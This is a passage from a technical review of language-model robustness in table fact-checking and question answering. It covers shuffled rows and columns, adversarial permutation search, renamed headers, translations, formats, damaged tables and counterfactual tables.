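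| Model | Same request again | Rows shuffled | Columns shuffled | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rows shuffled | Accuracy, columns shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.9 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 88.2 |
| Kev-27B | 0.1 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 88.8 | 88.3 | 87.9 |
| Clef | 0.4 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 85.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.7 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.7 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 79.4 |
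| GPT-6 Luna | 13.5 | 18.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 75.0 | 75.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.0 | 11.6 | 12.7 | 78.7 | 77.8 | 78.3 |

Most of GPT-6 Luna's verdict changes are random variation, although it looks like the most fragile model. When it received the same request again, it changed 13.5 percent of its verdicts, and its accuracy was 75.6 percent, about the same as after a shuffle. Random variation explains little of the change in the other six models' verdicts.

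Reordering hardly changed the models' accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B changed about 8 percent of its verdicts when the rows were reordered, but its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Since there are only two possible verdicts, about 4 percent of its verdicts went from right to wrong and about as many went from wrong to right.

Zhang and colleagues explain this balance by the model's margin, the gap between the log-probabilities of its chosen answer and the best alternative. If a new layout shifts the margin by a small and nearly random amount, only borderline verdicts will change, and those are right about as often as they are wrong. In the decision models, the rates of changed verdicts they calculated from the margin closely matched the observed rates.

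The confidence figures support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues counted the claims on which a model changed its verdict under at least one of ten rewrites, five of the order and five of the format. This time they excluded the position-word claims. Kev-27B changed 2.5 percent of its verdicts in the highest-probability quarter and 53.3 percent in the lowest.

The rates for most of these models are not far below those of RoBERTa-large in 2021, but the comparison is loose because InfoTabS has a third verdict to switch to and its tables have a different form. The 2026 language models used only 8 to 12 tokens per verdict on average, so the results don't show how they would do if they reasoned first.

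Giving a model tools may matter more. The models that Shi and colleagues tested could run code, and row and column shuffles were among the less damaging of the edits that should not change the answer. A program that selects a column by name and adds up its values gets the same total regardless of how the rows and columns are ordered.

### Searching for the worst order

A random shuffle tests how a model handles a typical new order. Dong and colleagues wanted to find the order that harms a model most, and in 2026 they published Adversarial Table Permutation, a method for finding harmful orders. They applied it to question answering.

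A table can be represented as a grid **T** with a header row, *n* data rows and *m* columns. A legal permutation has the form P_r **T** P_c, where P_r reorders the rows and P_c reorders the columns. Both are permutation matrices, which are square grids of zeros with a single 1 in every row and column. The top-left entry of P_r must be 1 so that the header row stays on top. There are n! × m! legal permutations, so a table with eight data rows and eight columns has about 1.6 billion. Adding one row and one column raises the number to about 130 billion.

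Trying them all is hopeless, so the method turns the search into one that can proceed in small steps:

1. **Choose a smooth target.** A score for the written answer jumps from one value to another. Dong and colleagues instead use the model's loss on the correct answer, which rises gradually as the model gives that answer a lower probability. The search tries to make the loss as large as possible.
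2. **Allow partial moves.** They replace the permutation matrices with doubly stochastic ones, whose entries can be any numbers from 0 to 1 as long as every row and column adds up to 1. With two rows, the matrix with 0.7 and 0.3 in its first row and 0.3 and 0.7 in its second is 70 percent "leave them" and 30 percent "swap them". A theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that every doubly stochastic matrix is such a mixture of permutations.
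3. **Keep the matrices valid.** The search adjusts two grids of unrestricted numbers. A procedure named after Sinkhorn makes the numbers positive, then divides each row by its sum and each column by its sum, over and over, until both add up to 1.
4. **Project back.** A real table can't have 70 percent of a row in one place. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching problems, finds the permutation matrix that overlaps most with the mixture. In the two-row example it leaves the rows where they are, because that choice collects 0.7 + 0.7 and a swap only 0.3 + 0.3.

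During the search, the model receives blended word vectors, but its position numbers must be whole, so they follow the projected permutation. If a blend is far from any real order, the measured loss is misleading. To prevent this, Dong and colleagues subtract an entropy-based penalty, which is large when the matrix entries are spread out and zero when they are all 0 or 1. After 20 rounds, they project the matrices once more and test the model on the resulting table.

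The search takes about 10 seconds per question on one A100 graphics processor. It needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it doesn't work directly on closed models such as GPT-4o.

In one of their examples, a table lists nine sports competitions and the question asks which had the largest average attendance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly from the original table, choosing the State of Origin series, with 62,202. When the table was permuted, it copied out the rows with garbled figures and gave the maximum as 62, without naming a competition. Its attention to the cell with the correct name fell by more than a factor of four. The example illustrates the failure but does not establish its cause, because it is a single case and the two answers consist of different words.

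### Results on WikiTableQuestions

Gemini-2.5 compared each answer with the reference answer and scored the match from 0 to 1, without seeing the table. Its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with human ratings. The averages on WikiTableQuestions were:

| Model | Original order | One random order | Worst of 20 random orders | Worst order found by the gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
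| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| TableLLM-8B | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | not possible |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | not possible |

For the closed models, Dong and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search, which keeps the most harmful orders and recombines them. With 30 queries per question, it lowered GPT-4o's score to 0.63 and Gemini-2.5's to 0.60, barely below their scores on the worst of 20 random orders.

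The random-order losses are surprisingly large. GPT-4o lost 0.17 here and 0.28 on TAT, where it fell from 0.96 to 0.68. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.49 to 0.28 on TAT. In the TabFact experiments, by contrast, most models lost about 0.01, partly because a guess is more likely to be right when there are only two possible verdicts.

Another part may come from the tables. This method treats only the top row as a header, so a shuffle can separate a subheading in a financial table from the rows it introduces. Searching the questions for words like "first" wouldn't find these cases. Measuring how well people answer the same questions from shuffled tables would settle this, but Dong and colleagues don't report it.

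### Why columns may matter more

For most of the open models, reordering only the columns lowered scores more than reordering only the rows. On WikiTableQuestions, the gradient search lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 0.46 to 0.35 with rows alone and to 0.31 with columns alone, even though the average table there has 10 rows and 5 columns, which allow millions of row orders but only 120 column orders. GPT-4o scored 0.91 with the rows reversed and 0.82 with the columns reversed. *MMTU* (2025), a benchmark of many table tasks, also reports a larger drop from shuffling columns than from shuffling rows.

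Dong and colleagues offer a possible reason why moving columns does more damage than moving rows. Software usually flattens a table row by row, so moving a row keeps the words inside it in order, while moving a column changes the order of words in every row. They didn't test this, but a simple check would be to flatten the same tables column by column. If they are right, moving rows should then do more damage.

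People's habits may also explain why order matters. *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024) found that shuffling columns lowered the accuracy of a model that predicts missing values. It suggests that people put columns in a helpful order, such as with the date first or a stock's high and low prices side by side. Shuffling would then make the table harder to interpret, even though all the facts remain.

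In the TabFact results, five of the seven models changed more verdicts after a column shuffle than after a row shuffle, but by no more than two percentage points. The row figures also include claims with position words, for which a changed verdict could be correct.

### Average and worst-case sensitivity

For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary random order caused 0.14 of the total loss of 0.21, or two thirds. Choosing the worst of 20 random orders added 0.03, and the gradient search added another 0.04. A tester without access to a model's internals can therefore find most of the weakness by shuffling the table.

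A model with a small average drop can still have a much larger worst-case drop. On FeTaQA, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.94 to 0.90 under one random order, and to 0.77 for the worst of 20. The average matters most to someone who checks many unrelated tables in whatever layout they arrive, while the worst case matters when the person supplying the table wants a particular verdict and can try different layouts until one produces it.

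Worst-case figures need a control for random variation, and Zhang and colleagues provide one. If a model changes a share *p* of its verdicts when it receives the same request again, then *k* independent attempts would produce at least one change in up to 1 − (1 − p)^k of cases. Across ten rewrites, GPT-6 Luna changed its verdict at least once on 60.8 percent of claims, but by this formula repetition alone could explain changes on up to 76.5 percent. Kev-27B changed its verdict at least once on 18.3 percent of claims, and repetition could explain changes on only 1.5 percent. Dong and colleagues report no such control, so their worst-of-20 scores may be partly due to chance if the models' answers varied between runs.

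The choice of models also limits what the adversarial results show about current systems. The gradient search covered open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, none of which scored above 0.50 even on the original tables. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 were much stronger, but they were tested only on random shuffles, reversals and the evolutionary search, and newer models have since replaced them. Nobody has yet published a comparable search for the worst order on TabFact with a 2026 model that reasons before it answers.

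## Renamed headers, changed formats and malformed tables

Renaming a table's columns, translating it, converting it to another format or damaging it in copying doesn't change the correct verdict on a hypothesis if a reader can still recover every fact. A table with new headers or in a new format is still correct, so the model only has to read it. A damaged table may contain false information if taken literally, so the model has to detect and correct the error before judging the hypothesis.

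### One table in several forms

These three rows, with the airport names shortened, come from a table used in Dutta and colleagues' study of damaged tables. They entail the hypothesis that Belfast handled fewer than 100,000 passengers.

| Rank | Airport | Passengers handled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amsterdam | 105,349 |
| 2 | Belfast | 92,502 |
| 3 | Faro | 71,676 |

With synonyms, the headers might be "Position", "Airport" and "Travellers served". With abbreviations, they might be "Rk", "Airport" and "Pax", the travel industry's short form for passengers. The header and the Belfast row look like this in Markdown, JSON and HTML:

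```
| Rank | Airport | Passengers handled |
|------|---------|--------------------|
| 2    | Belfast | 92,502             |

[{"Rank": "2", "Airport": "Belfast", "Passengers handled": "92,502"}]

<table>
<tr><th>Rank</th><th>Airport</th><th>Passengers handled</th></tr>
<tr><td>2</td><td>Belfast</td><td>92,502</td></tr>
</table>
```

This JSON layout repeats the header beside every value. In Markdown and HTML the headers appear only once, so a model has to match the third value in a row to the third header. Belfast's figure is 92,502 in all of these versions, but not in the next one:

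| Rank | Airport | Passengers handled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amsterdam | |
| 2 | Belfast | 105,349 |
| 3 | Faro | 92,502 |
| | | 71,676 |

Read literally, this table contradicts the hypothesis. But the blank cell at the top and the number without an airport at the bottom suggest that the last column has shifted down by one row. Moving it back up restores the entailment.

### Renamed and rearranged columns

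For RobuT, their question-answering benchmark, Zhao and colleagues hired 15 graduate students to edit tables and questions by hand. The students replaced headers with synonyms, such as "second place" for "runner-up", or with abbreviations that suited the table. They did not change the values in individual cells, because that might have changed the answers. Besides shuffling, they edited the contents of tables in three ways:

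- **Splitting a column:** "Score" becomes "Home Team Score" and "Away Team Score".
- **Removing a column:** a ranking disappears if a reader can work it out from the total points.
- **Adding a column:** a related column from a similar table on the web joins the original ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3 and four models built or trained for tables. They fine-tuned the four table models on unedited questions and gave GPT-3 two worked examples instead. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage points of accuracy a model lost, first on WikiTableQuestions and then on WikiSQL, whose simpler questions mostly require filtering rows by a column's values.

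| Edit | TAPAS | TableFormer | TAPEX | OmniTab | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym headers | 6.2 / 19.0 | 5.9 / 16.7 | 5.9 / 14.8 | 4.5 / 11.6 | 1.8 / 3.6 |
| Abbreviated headers | 8.3 / 22.2 | 8.2 / 23.3 | 6.1 / 12.2 | 2.8 / 8.9 | 2.3 / 3.4 |
| Column split | 8.4 / 37.9 | 7.5 / 35.2 | 13.4 / 38.8 | 11.6 / 37.4 | 5.7 / 24.7 |
| Column removed | 2.7 / 5.9 | 3.3 / 7.9 | 2.3 / 7.1 | 2.4 / 6.5 | 0.5 / 3.5 |
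| Column added | 1.8 / 8.2 | 3.2 / 8.1 | 7.0 / 16.5 | 4.4 / 13.0 | 4.5 / 7.8 |

Renaming headers did far more damage on WikiSQL, probably because its questions tend to name the column they need. A model can then find the column by matching words, which no longer works once the header is renamed. TableFormer's design protects it from reordering but not from renaming, and its performance fell about as much as TAPAS's.

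GPT-3's accuracy fell much less. On WikiTableQuestions it also started lower, so it had less room to fall, but on WikiSQL it started at about 78 percent, close to the others, and still lost less than four points. It had not been fine-tuned on these questions, so it had less chance to learn that the right header usually repeats a word from the question. Its figures come from only 200 examples per edit, so a loss of 1.8 points is about four questions.

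Splitting columns caused the largest losses, but some of these may come from the scoring rather than the models. If the reference answer is a score of "2–1", the edited table no longer has a cell with that value, and a model that copies out one half is marked wrong. This problem would mostly disappear in inference, because the label "entailed" doesn't depend on how many columns the score takes up. Zhao and colleagues left table fact-checking to later research, so they didn't measure how often a new header would change a verdict.

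### Translated tables and hypotheses

Headers are also hard to translate because their meaning often depends on the topic. The French for "Length" is "durée" in a table about a film but "longueur" in one about an object. Minhas, Shankhdhar and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *XINFOTABS* when they machine-translated InfoTabS into nine languages.

They first considered translating each table whole, but the software moved or dropped the punctuation between cells, which made rows run together. They therefore translated one row at a time, with the table's category in front, as in "Sports | Focus | Punching, Striking". They also put names in quotation marks to stop the software from translating them. Without the marks, it had turned the surname in "Alice Sheets" into the French word for bed sheets.

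To check the results, they translated samples back into English. Three automatic measures compared the meaning of the texts, and five students marked whether each returned text meant the same as the original. The students ignored small mistakes in grammar but had to reject any difference in a number or date. They never judged the foreign text, so a low score can also come from a mistake in the translation back into English.

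The model in the next table is XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual version of RoBERTa already trained on inference between sentence pairs. It scored 76 percent on the English alpha-1 set. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of sampled texts that kept their meaning, and the other three show percentage accuracy on alpha-1.

| Language | Tables that kept their meaning | Hypotheses that kept their meaning | Both translated | Only hypothesis translated | Both translated, then returned to English |
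|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 95 | 87 | 75 | 73 | 73 |
| French | 92 | 86 | 74 | 73 | 73 |
| Spanish | 92 | 94 | 74 | 73 | 72 |
| Afrikaans | 89 | 83 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Russian | 87 | 74 | 71 | 72 | 72 |
| Chinese | 79 | 72 | 73 | 73 | 71 |
| Korean | 76 | 82 | 71 | 72 | 69 |
| Hindi | 79 | 73 | 71 | 71 | 70 |
| Arabic | 71 | 51 | 68 | 68 | 62 |

When both the table and the hypothesis were translated, accuracy was 1 to 8 points lower than in English. Leaving the table in English changed average accuracy across the nine languages by at most about half a point on each of the three test sets. An English table contains no translation errors, but the model has to match words across two languages, and these effects may cancel out. The main experiments don't include a translated table with an English hypothesis, so they don't measure the effect of translating the table alone.

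Some of the loss comes from the translations rather than the model. In the last column, the model was trained and tested on English, so how well it handles Arabic could not affect the result. It still scored 14 points lower on text that had been translated into Arabic and back. Arabic also had the worst translations, and only about half of the sampled hypotheses kept their meaning after the round trip.

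The averages also don't show changes in individual verdicts. Minhas and colleagues compared the English and French models on the same alpha-1 examples. Both were right on 66.94 percent, only the English model on 9.22 percent, and only the French model on 6.56 percent. Their accuracy therefore differed by less than three points, although one was right and the other wrong on nearly 16 percent of examples. For the English and Hindi models, that figure was 18 percent. But the models were trained separately, and two English models from separate training runs would also disagree on some examples.

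People often check a claim in their own language against an English table. *Bilingual Tabular Inference* (2022) tests this by pairing the original InfoTabS tables with hypotheses translated into eleven Indian languages, and reports that accuracy can come close to a monolingual system's. Newer language models have made it easier to translate a whole table at once. *M3TQA* (2025), a question-answering benchmark, used DeepSeek and GPT-4o to translate tables as two-dimensional lists and then correct individual cells, before people checked the results.

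### Markdown, JSON, HTML and images

In the early TabFact experiments, BERT did better than guessing only when tables were flattened into text in certain ways. Newer models can read all the common formats, but their answers sometimes change with the format.

*The Mighty ToRR* tests 14 models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets, with about 100 examples from each. It presents every table in seven formats, including JSON and HTML. Each format appears once with the table unchanged and four times with a structural change, such as shuffled rows or rows turned into columns, which makes 35 versions. The benchmark's robustness score is

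R = 1 − average of (highest score − lowest score)

where the highest and lowest scores are those of a single example across its 35 versions. On TabFact, an answer scores either 0 or 1. The difference is therefore 0 if the model is always right or always wrong, and 1 if it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

The table below shows results for some of the models. The first two columns are averages over all ten datasets, and the third is accuracy on TabFact, averaged over the 35 versions.

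| Model | Average score | Robustness score | TabFact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

No format was consistently best. The choice of format changed any one model's average score by at most 0.06, but scores on individual examples varied widely. Similarly, reordering changed many verdicts on TabFact but barely changed accuracy.

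A robustness score of 0.70 may make a model look less reliable than it is. As with worst-case accuracy, a single wrong answer counts against the model, so one that was right 99 percent of the time on each version of a TabFact claim, with independent errors, would score only 0.70. The score also combines changes of format with changes of structure, so it doesn't isolate the effect of format.

When models were tested on only one version of each table, their ranking depended heavily on which version the tester chose. Testing 50 examples in two versions gave about as stable a ranking as testing 100 examples in one.

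Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TABVERSE*, isolate the effect of format better. They took 700 questions and claims from five datasets, including TabFact and FEVEROUS, wrote each table in HTML, LaTeX and Markdown, and made an image from each version. They compared average accuracy across the formats, which does not show how many individual answers changed.

The next table shows percentage accuracy when the models received the tables as text. The figures in brackets also include correct answers found inside longer responses.

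| Model | HTML | LaTeX | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.71 (72.29) | 65.00 (71.86) | 65.43 (72.86) |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.43 (66.00) | 57.29 (65.29) | 58.00 (66.57) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.43 (59.14) | 51.29 (56.57) | 53.14 (58.86) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.14 (61.43) | 48.43 (60.86) | 46.57 (62.57) |

Changing the table format changed the scores of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 by less than a point. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 4.6 points lower in Markdown than in HTML, but Markdown was its best format under the lenient count. The format therefore seems to have affected how the model phrased its answers more than whether it found them. This kind of error is less likely in natural language inference, where the model chooses a verdict from a fixed list.

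The two strongest models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored low partly because of how Ahsan and colleagues chose the questions. They used these same two models to sort questions into easy and hard, then took 350 of each, which guaranteed that the models would fail on many of them.

HTML had a clearer advantage in tests of structure, such as counting the rows or naming the first cell below the header. Gemma 3 27B scored 67.4 percent on these tests with HTML, 56.9 with LaTeX and 53.4 with Markdown. Models often mistook the header for the first row of data, and HTML's tag for header cells may have helped prevent that.

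Images lowered accuracy for some models but not others. Gemma 3 12B did about 10 points worse with images than with text, while Gemini 3 Flash did equally well with both.

Two of the seven question categories, with 200 items between them, ask whether a statement is true. Models scored higher on these than on most other questions, as expected when a random guess is right half the time. The scores by format combine all seven categories, so they don't measure how format affects fact-checking alone.

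### Damaged tables

Dutta and colleagues studied tables that a careful reader could repair. They sampled 500 questions with their tables from WikiTableQuestions and wrote programs that damaged the tables in places that mattered to the answers, producing 3,891 candidates. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected candidates that had lost their meaning, leaving 1,195. It then rejected those in which the damage did not change how to work out the answer, leaving 640. Five people checked these and accepted 506, based on 316 tables.

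The reliability of the last step is uncertain. On 100 examples that more than one person checked, the annotators agreed 83 percent of the time. But they accepted about four in five of the candidates overall, and people who accept most examples will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.11. Another measure, which is less distorted by lopsided labels, gave 0.79. Also, the annotators judged whether examples were valid, which doesn't show how often people answer the questions correctly from the damaged tables.

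The models received a Markdown copy of the table, an image of it, or only the file. Some could also write and run code. In a second test, the instructions were to look for misplaced or inconsistent data and correct it before answering. The results table gives accuracy in percent for models that received the Markdown copy.

| Model | Undamaged | Damaged | Damaged, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with code | 87.55 | 78.85 | 84.46 |
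| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.98 | 72.46 | 76.44 |
| GPT-5.4, with code | 83.99 | 65.02 | 74.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.42 | 60.87 | 64.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.70 | 55.25 | 55.95 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with code | 53.66 | 21.98 | 22.66 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 averaged 68 percent on damaged tables across all their settings, including images, and 74 percent when warned that a table might be damaged. The warning barely helped the two open models, since knowing that a table may be damaged is of little use to a model that can't repair it.

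Code alone doesn't solve the problem either. It protects a calculation from reordering, but a program will also use values in the wrong rows without raising an error. With both code and the warning, Opus recovered most of its lost performance.

Accuracy depended heavily on the type of damage. The next table shows accuracy in percent, before and after the warning, for the two models with code and a Markdown copy.

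| Damage | Example | Number of examples | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | "Scotland" becomes "5cot1and" | 101 | 79 → 91 | 64 → 79 |
| Stray characters | 235 becomes "2'35" | 38 | 95 → 95 | 89 → 95 |
| Mismatched labels | a weight in cubic centimetres | 32 | 75 → 81 | 53 → 69 |
| Swapped decimal signs | 2,345.65 becomes 2.345,65 | 70 | 90 → 91 | 74 → 86 |
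| Column slips up or down | the passenger figures above | 61 | 52 → 57 | 36 → 36 |
| Row slips sideways | a number lands under "Airport" | 56 | 100 → 100 | 73 → 91 |
| Merged cells | Amsterdam and Belfast share a row | 95 | 67 → 75 | 57 → 65 |
| Split row | one match takes up two rows | 31 | 87 → 94 | 94 → 90 |
| Footnote marks | an asterisk in a cell | 22 | 77 → 82 | 68 → 64 |

A row that slips sideways is easy to spot because it puts a number where a name should be. When a column slips down, every number is still a plausible passenger count, and only the gaps at the ends show the error. Opus did best on slipped columns when it had the warning and opened the file itself, without a Markdown copy, but it still got only 70 percent right.

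Swapping commas and decimal points falls between restating a table's contents and damaging them. A German writer would normally give Amsterdam's passenger figure as 105.349, and a table that uses this notation throughout is correct. An English reader can work out the intended number because an airport can't handle a fraction of a passenger. In a column of prices or distances, the same notation could leave the value uncertain.

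WikiTableQuestions is public, so a model might have memorized some answers instead of repairing the tables. Dutta and colleagues looked for signs of this and found no program with an answer written into it. They also examined 278 correct answers from the DeepSeek model and concluded that it had made a repair in every case, though in 17 of them its output didn't mention the repair.

Dutta and colleagues do not report accuracy on undamaged tables with the warning, so it is unclear whether the warning would also lead a model to "repair" sound tables that merely look unusual. There is some sign of this risk in the damaged tables, where GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on slipped columns in some settings when given the warning. The researchers think this may come from overcorrection.

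Their scoring also gives no credit to a model that reports the damage and declines to answer. TrustDABench, by contrast, treats declining as correct when two values conflict and nothing shows which is right. An inference test would need a rule for such cases too. One model might answer "neutral" because it can't tell whether the passenger column has shifted, while another answers "contradicted" because it relies on the misplaced figure. Marking both simply as wrong would hide the fact that only the first detected the problem.

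## Tables whose facts contradict the world

The tables in InfoTabS are Wikipedia infoboxes, and RoBERTa was pretrained partly on Wikipedia, so the model may have picked up the length of *Breakfast in America* before it received the album's table. When it labels H1 as entailed, we can't tell whether it used the Length row or a fact from pretraining, because the two agree.

A counterfactual table contains facts that conflict with public knowledge. If someone changes the album's length in the table to 125 minutes, the table contradicts hypothesis H1, although text about the real album still supports it. The same conflict can arise in ordinary use. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, mention recently updated records and what-if analyses, whose values differ from public knowledge for good reason.

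Whether a model answers from memory or from the wording of the hypothesis, its verdict doesn't depend on the table. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) traces the first behavior to pre-training and the second to patterns in the dataset used for supervised training. A test for memory has to tell the two apart.

### Three ways to make a false table

Gupta and colleagues made counterfactual InfoTabS tables in three ways. The first two preserve the verdict and the third flips it.

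**Swapping a value.** They looked for two tables with hypotheses that depend on the same key, then exchanged the values. The hypotheses moved too, with the names changed to match. In their example, the album trades its Length value with the film *Bridesmaids*:

| | Breakfast in America | Bridesmaids |
|---|---|---|
| Length before the swap | 46:06 | 125 minutes |
| Length after the swap | 125 minutes | 46:06 |
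| Hypothesis that arrives with the value | the album runs for over 3 hours | the film is a pop album of 46 minutes |

The claim about 3 hours is false whenever the length is 125 minutes, so its label carries over without any new annotation.

The swap works less well for H1, which depends on both the Genre and Length rows. Only the length has moved, so nothing in the *Bridesmaids* table supports the words "pop album". The swap preserves a verdict only if every relevant row moves with the hypothesis.

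Changing the album table's title from *Breakfast in America* to *Bridesmaids*, while keeping all seven rows, makes the table entail the claim that *Bridesmaids* is a 46-minute pop album. The claim follows from the Genre and Length rows.

Three annotators edited facts in the tables by hand to flip the verdict without changing the hypothesis. They made 942 such examples from alpha-1 and 885 from the training set.

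A false table exposes memory only if the table and the real world lead to different verdicts:

| Altered table | Hypothesis | Verdict from the table | Verdict from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Album, 125 minutes | The album runs for over 3 hours | contradicted | contradicted |
| Album, 125 minutes | The album runs for over 2 hours | entailed | contradicted |
| Album rows, titled *Bridesmaids* | *Bridesmaids* is a pop album of 46 minutes | entailed | contradicted |
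| Album, released in December | H2, released at the end of 1979 | entailed | contradicted |
| Album, 125 minutes | H1, a pop album of 46 minutes | contradicted | entailed |

The first row, which is the paper's example, can't show whether a model is relying on memory, because a model that remembers the real album and a model that reads the table will both call the claim false. This is probably common in the two label-preserving sets, since a claim that is false of one film or album is usually false of another. The entailed hypotheses in those sets are the informative ones.

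The hand-edited examples don't have this weakness, because the new verdict is the opposite of the old one. But the hypothesis hasn't changed, so any misleading clue in its wording also favours the old verdict.

### Accuracy on the false tables

Gupta and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large without further training on the altered tables. The accuracies, in percent, exclude neutral hypotheses:

| Examples | Model | Original | Label-preserving | Label-flipping |
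|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-1 | with table | 71.99 | 69.65 | 44.01 |
| alpha-1 | hypothesis-only | 60.89 | 58.19 | 27.68 |
| Training set | with table | 94.38 | 78.53 | 48.70 |
| Training set | hypothesis-only | 99.94 | 82.23 | 0.06 |

On alpha-1, the full model lost only 2.34 points when the false tables preserved the verdict. The hypothesis-only model, which gets no table, lost 2.70 points, so the new names in the hypotheses could explain the whole drop. The contradicted hypotheses may still be masking a memory effect among the entailed ones, but checking this would require separate figures for the two verdicts, and the paper gives only the average.

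The label-flipping tables cost the full model 28 points. Memory, wording and faulty labels could all contribute to that loss.

The training-set figures also reflect memorised labels, which a model can learn without remembering anything from Wikipedia.

### Memory or wording?

To separate the influence of wording from that of memory, Gupta and colleagues compared the full model's answers on each pair of tables with the hypothesis-only model's prediction. They reasoned that if the hypothesis-only model was wrong about the original table, wording couldn't explain why the full model was right. If the full model then got the altered table wrong, that would suggest it had relied on memory.

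The table gives the percentage of alpha-1 pairs on which the full model was right about only one version. The paper doesn't specify which altered tables these results cover, but the net loss of 27 points fits only the label-flipping ones.

| Hypothesis-only model, on the original | Full model right only on the original | Full model right only on the altered table |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 33.12 | 6.48 |
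| Wrong | 11.79 | 11.43 |

The full model was right only on the original table in 11.79 percent of pairs, a result Gupta and colleagues attribute to pre-trained knowledge. It was right only on the altered table almost as often, in about 108 of the 942 pairs compared with about 111. Memory of the real facts can't make a model right only on the altered table, but ordinary mistakes can, and they can just as easily make it right only on the original. A model with no memory of the facts could therefore get a similar percentage.

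However, wording probably inflates the mirror case. Suppose the hypothesis-only model labels H2 as entailed because of its wording. That label is wrong for the original table, where the release date is in March, but right for the altered one, where it is in December. A full model that relies on the same wording will answer "entailed" for both tables, so it will be counted in the mirror case without having used either date.

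This should happen often. When the hypothesis-only model got an original wrong, it answered either "neutral" or the opposite verdict. Its accuracies imply that it chose the opposite verdict, which is correct for the altered table, about seven times in ten. If wording and random mistakes were the only influences, the mirror case should have been clearly more common than the other.

Since the two were equally common, something must have biased the full model towards the original verdict. The cause could be memory or faulty labels, since about 13 percent of the flipped labels were wrong. If an edit failed to change the verdict, a model that read the altered table correctly would appear to have kept its old answer. Faulty labels could account for up to 5 of the 11.79 points if they were spread evenly. The full model may also have learned clues in the wording that the hypothesis-only model missed.

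The results are therefore consistent with some reliance on memory, but they don't measure it. The row with 33.12 percent can't help measure it, because wording and memory point to the same verdict there.

On the counterfactual set that Jain and colleagues made with TabPert, a hypothesis-only model did about as well as always giving the most common verdict. RoBERTa-large scored 61 percent with the tables, so it must have used some information from them.

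### Asking a model what it remembers

A more direct method is to ask the model whether the hypothesis is true before giving it any evidence. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, did this for inference between sentences, asking LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Unlike a hypothesis-only classifier, these models were not trained on the dataset's labels, so they had little chance to learn its patterns of wording.

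The verb phrase in each premise was then replaced with a random one, so that the premise no longer supported the hypothesis. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail that George Bush is a politician from Texas. The models wrongly answered "entailed" about twice as often when they had previously labeled the hypothesis true (1.9 times as often for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). A manual check found that 9.6 percent of the random premises accidentally entailed the hypothesis. These cases are too few to explain the doubling on their own, unless they were heavily concentrated among the hypotheses the models had labeled true.

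Names seem to trigger recall of what the models have memorised. In a second experiment, McKenna and colleagues kept the logic of each pair but changed the names, so that a sentence about India exporting rice might become one about Helsinki exporting apples. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3 percent of the entailed hypotheses with the original names, 66.5 percent with rare names and 55.3 percent with common ones. Telling the models to ignore what they had memorised made little difference.

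When titles are swapped, the size of the drop could depend on which titles the tester picks, because a well-known title such as *Bridesmaids* may bring up more competing facts than an obscure one.

### Replaced answers in table question answering

Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, tested twelve open models released between July 2023 and April 2024. For 141 questions from WikiTableQuestions, they altered the cell that held the answer. One question asks for the first venue of the Asian Games in a table of an athlete's results. The correct answer is "Bangkok, Thailand", and they replaced it in three ways:

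- with a plausible false answer of the same type, here "Beijing", which GPT-3.5 supplied
- with a meaningless string of letters, digits and symbols
- with nothing, so that the answer was missing

They also removed the whole table, using a slightly larger set of 204 questions. The large models had more than 40 billion parameters and the small ones fewer than 10 billion. The figures are the average percentage of exact matches. When the answer or the table is missing, a match means the model gave the original answer anyway.

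| Condition | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 36 | 25 |
| Plausible false answer | 21 | 14 |
| Meaningless string | 14 | 10 |
| Answer missing | 7 | 3 |
| No table | 6 | 2 |

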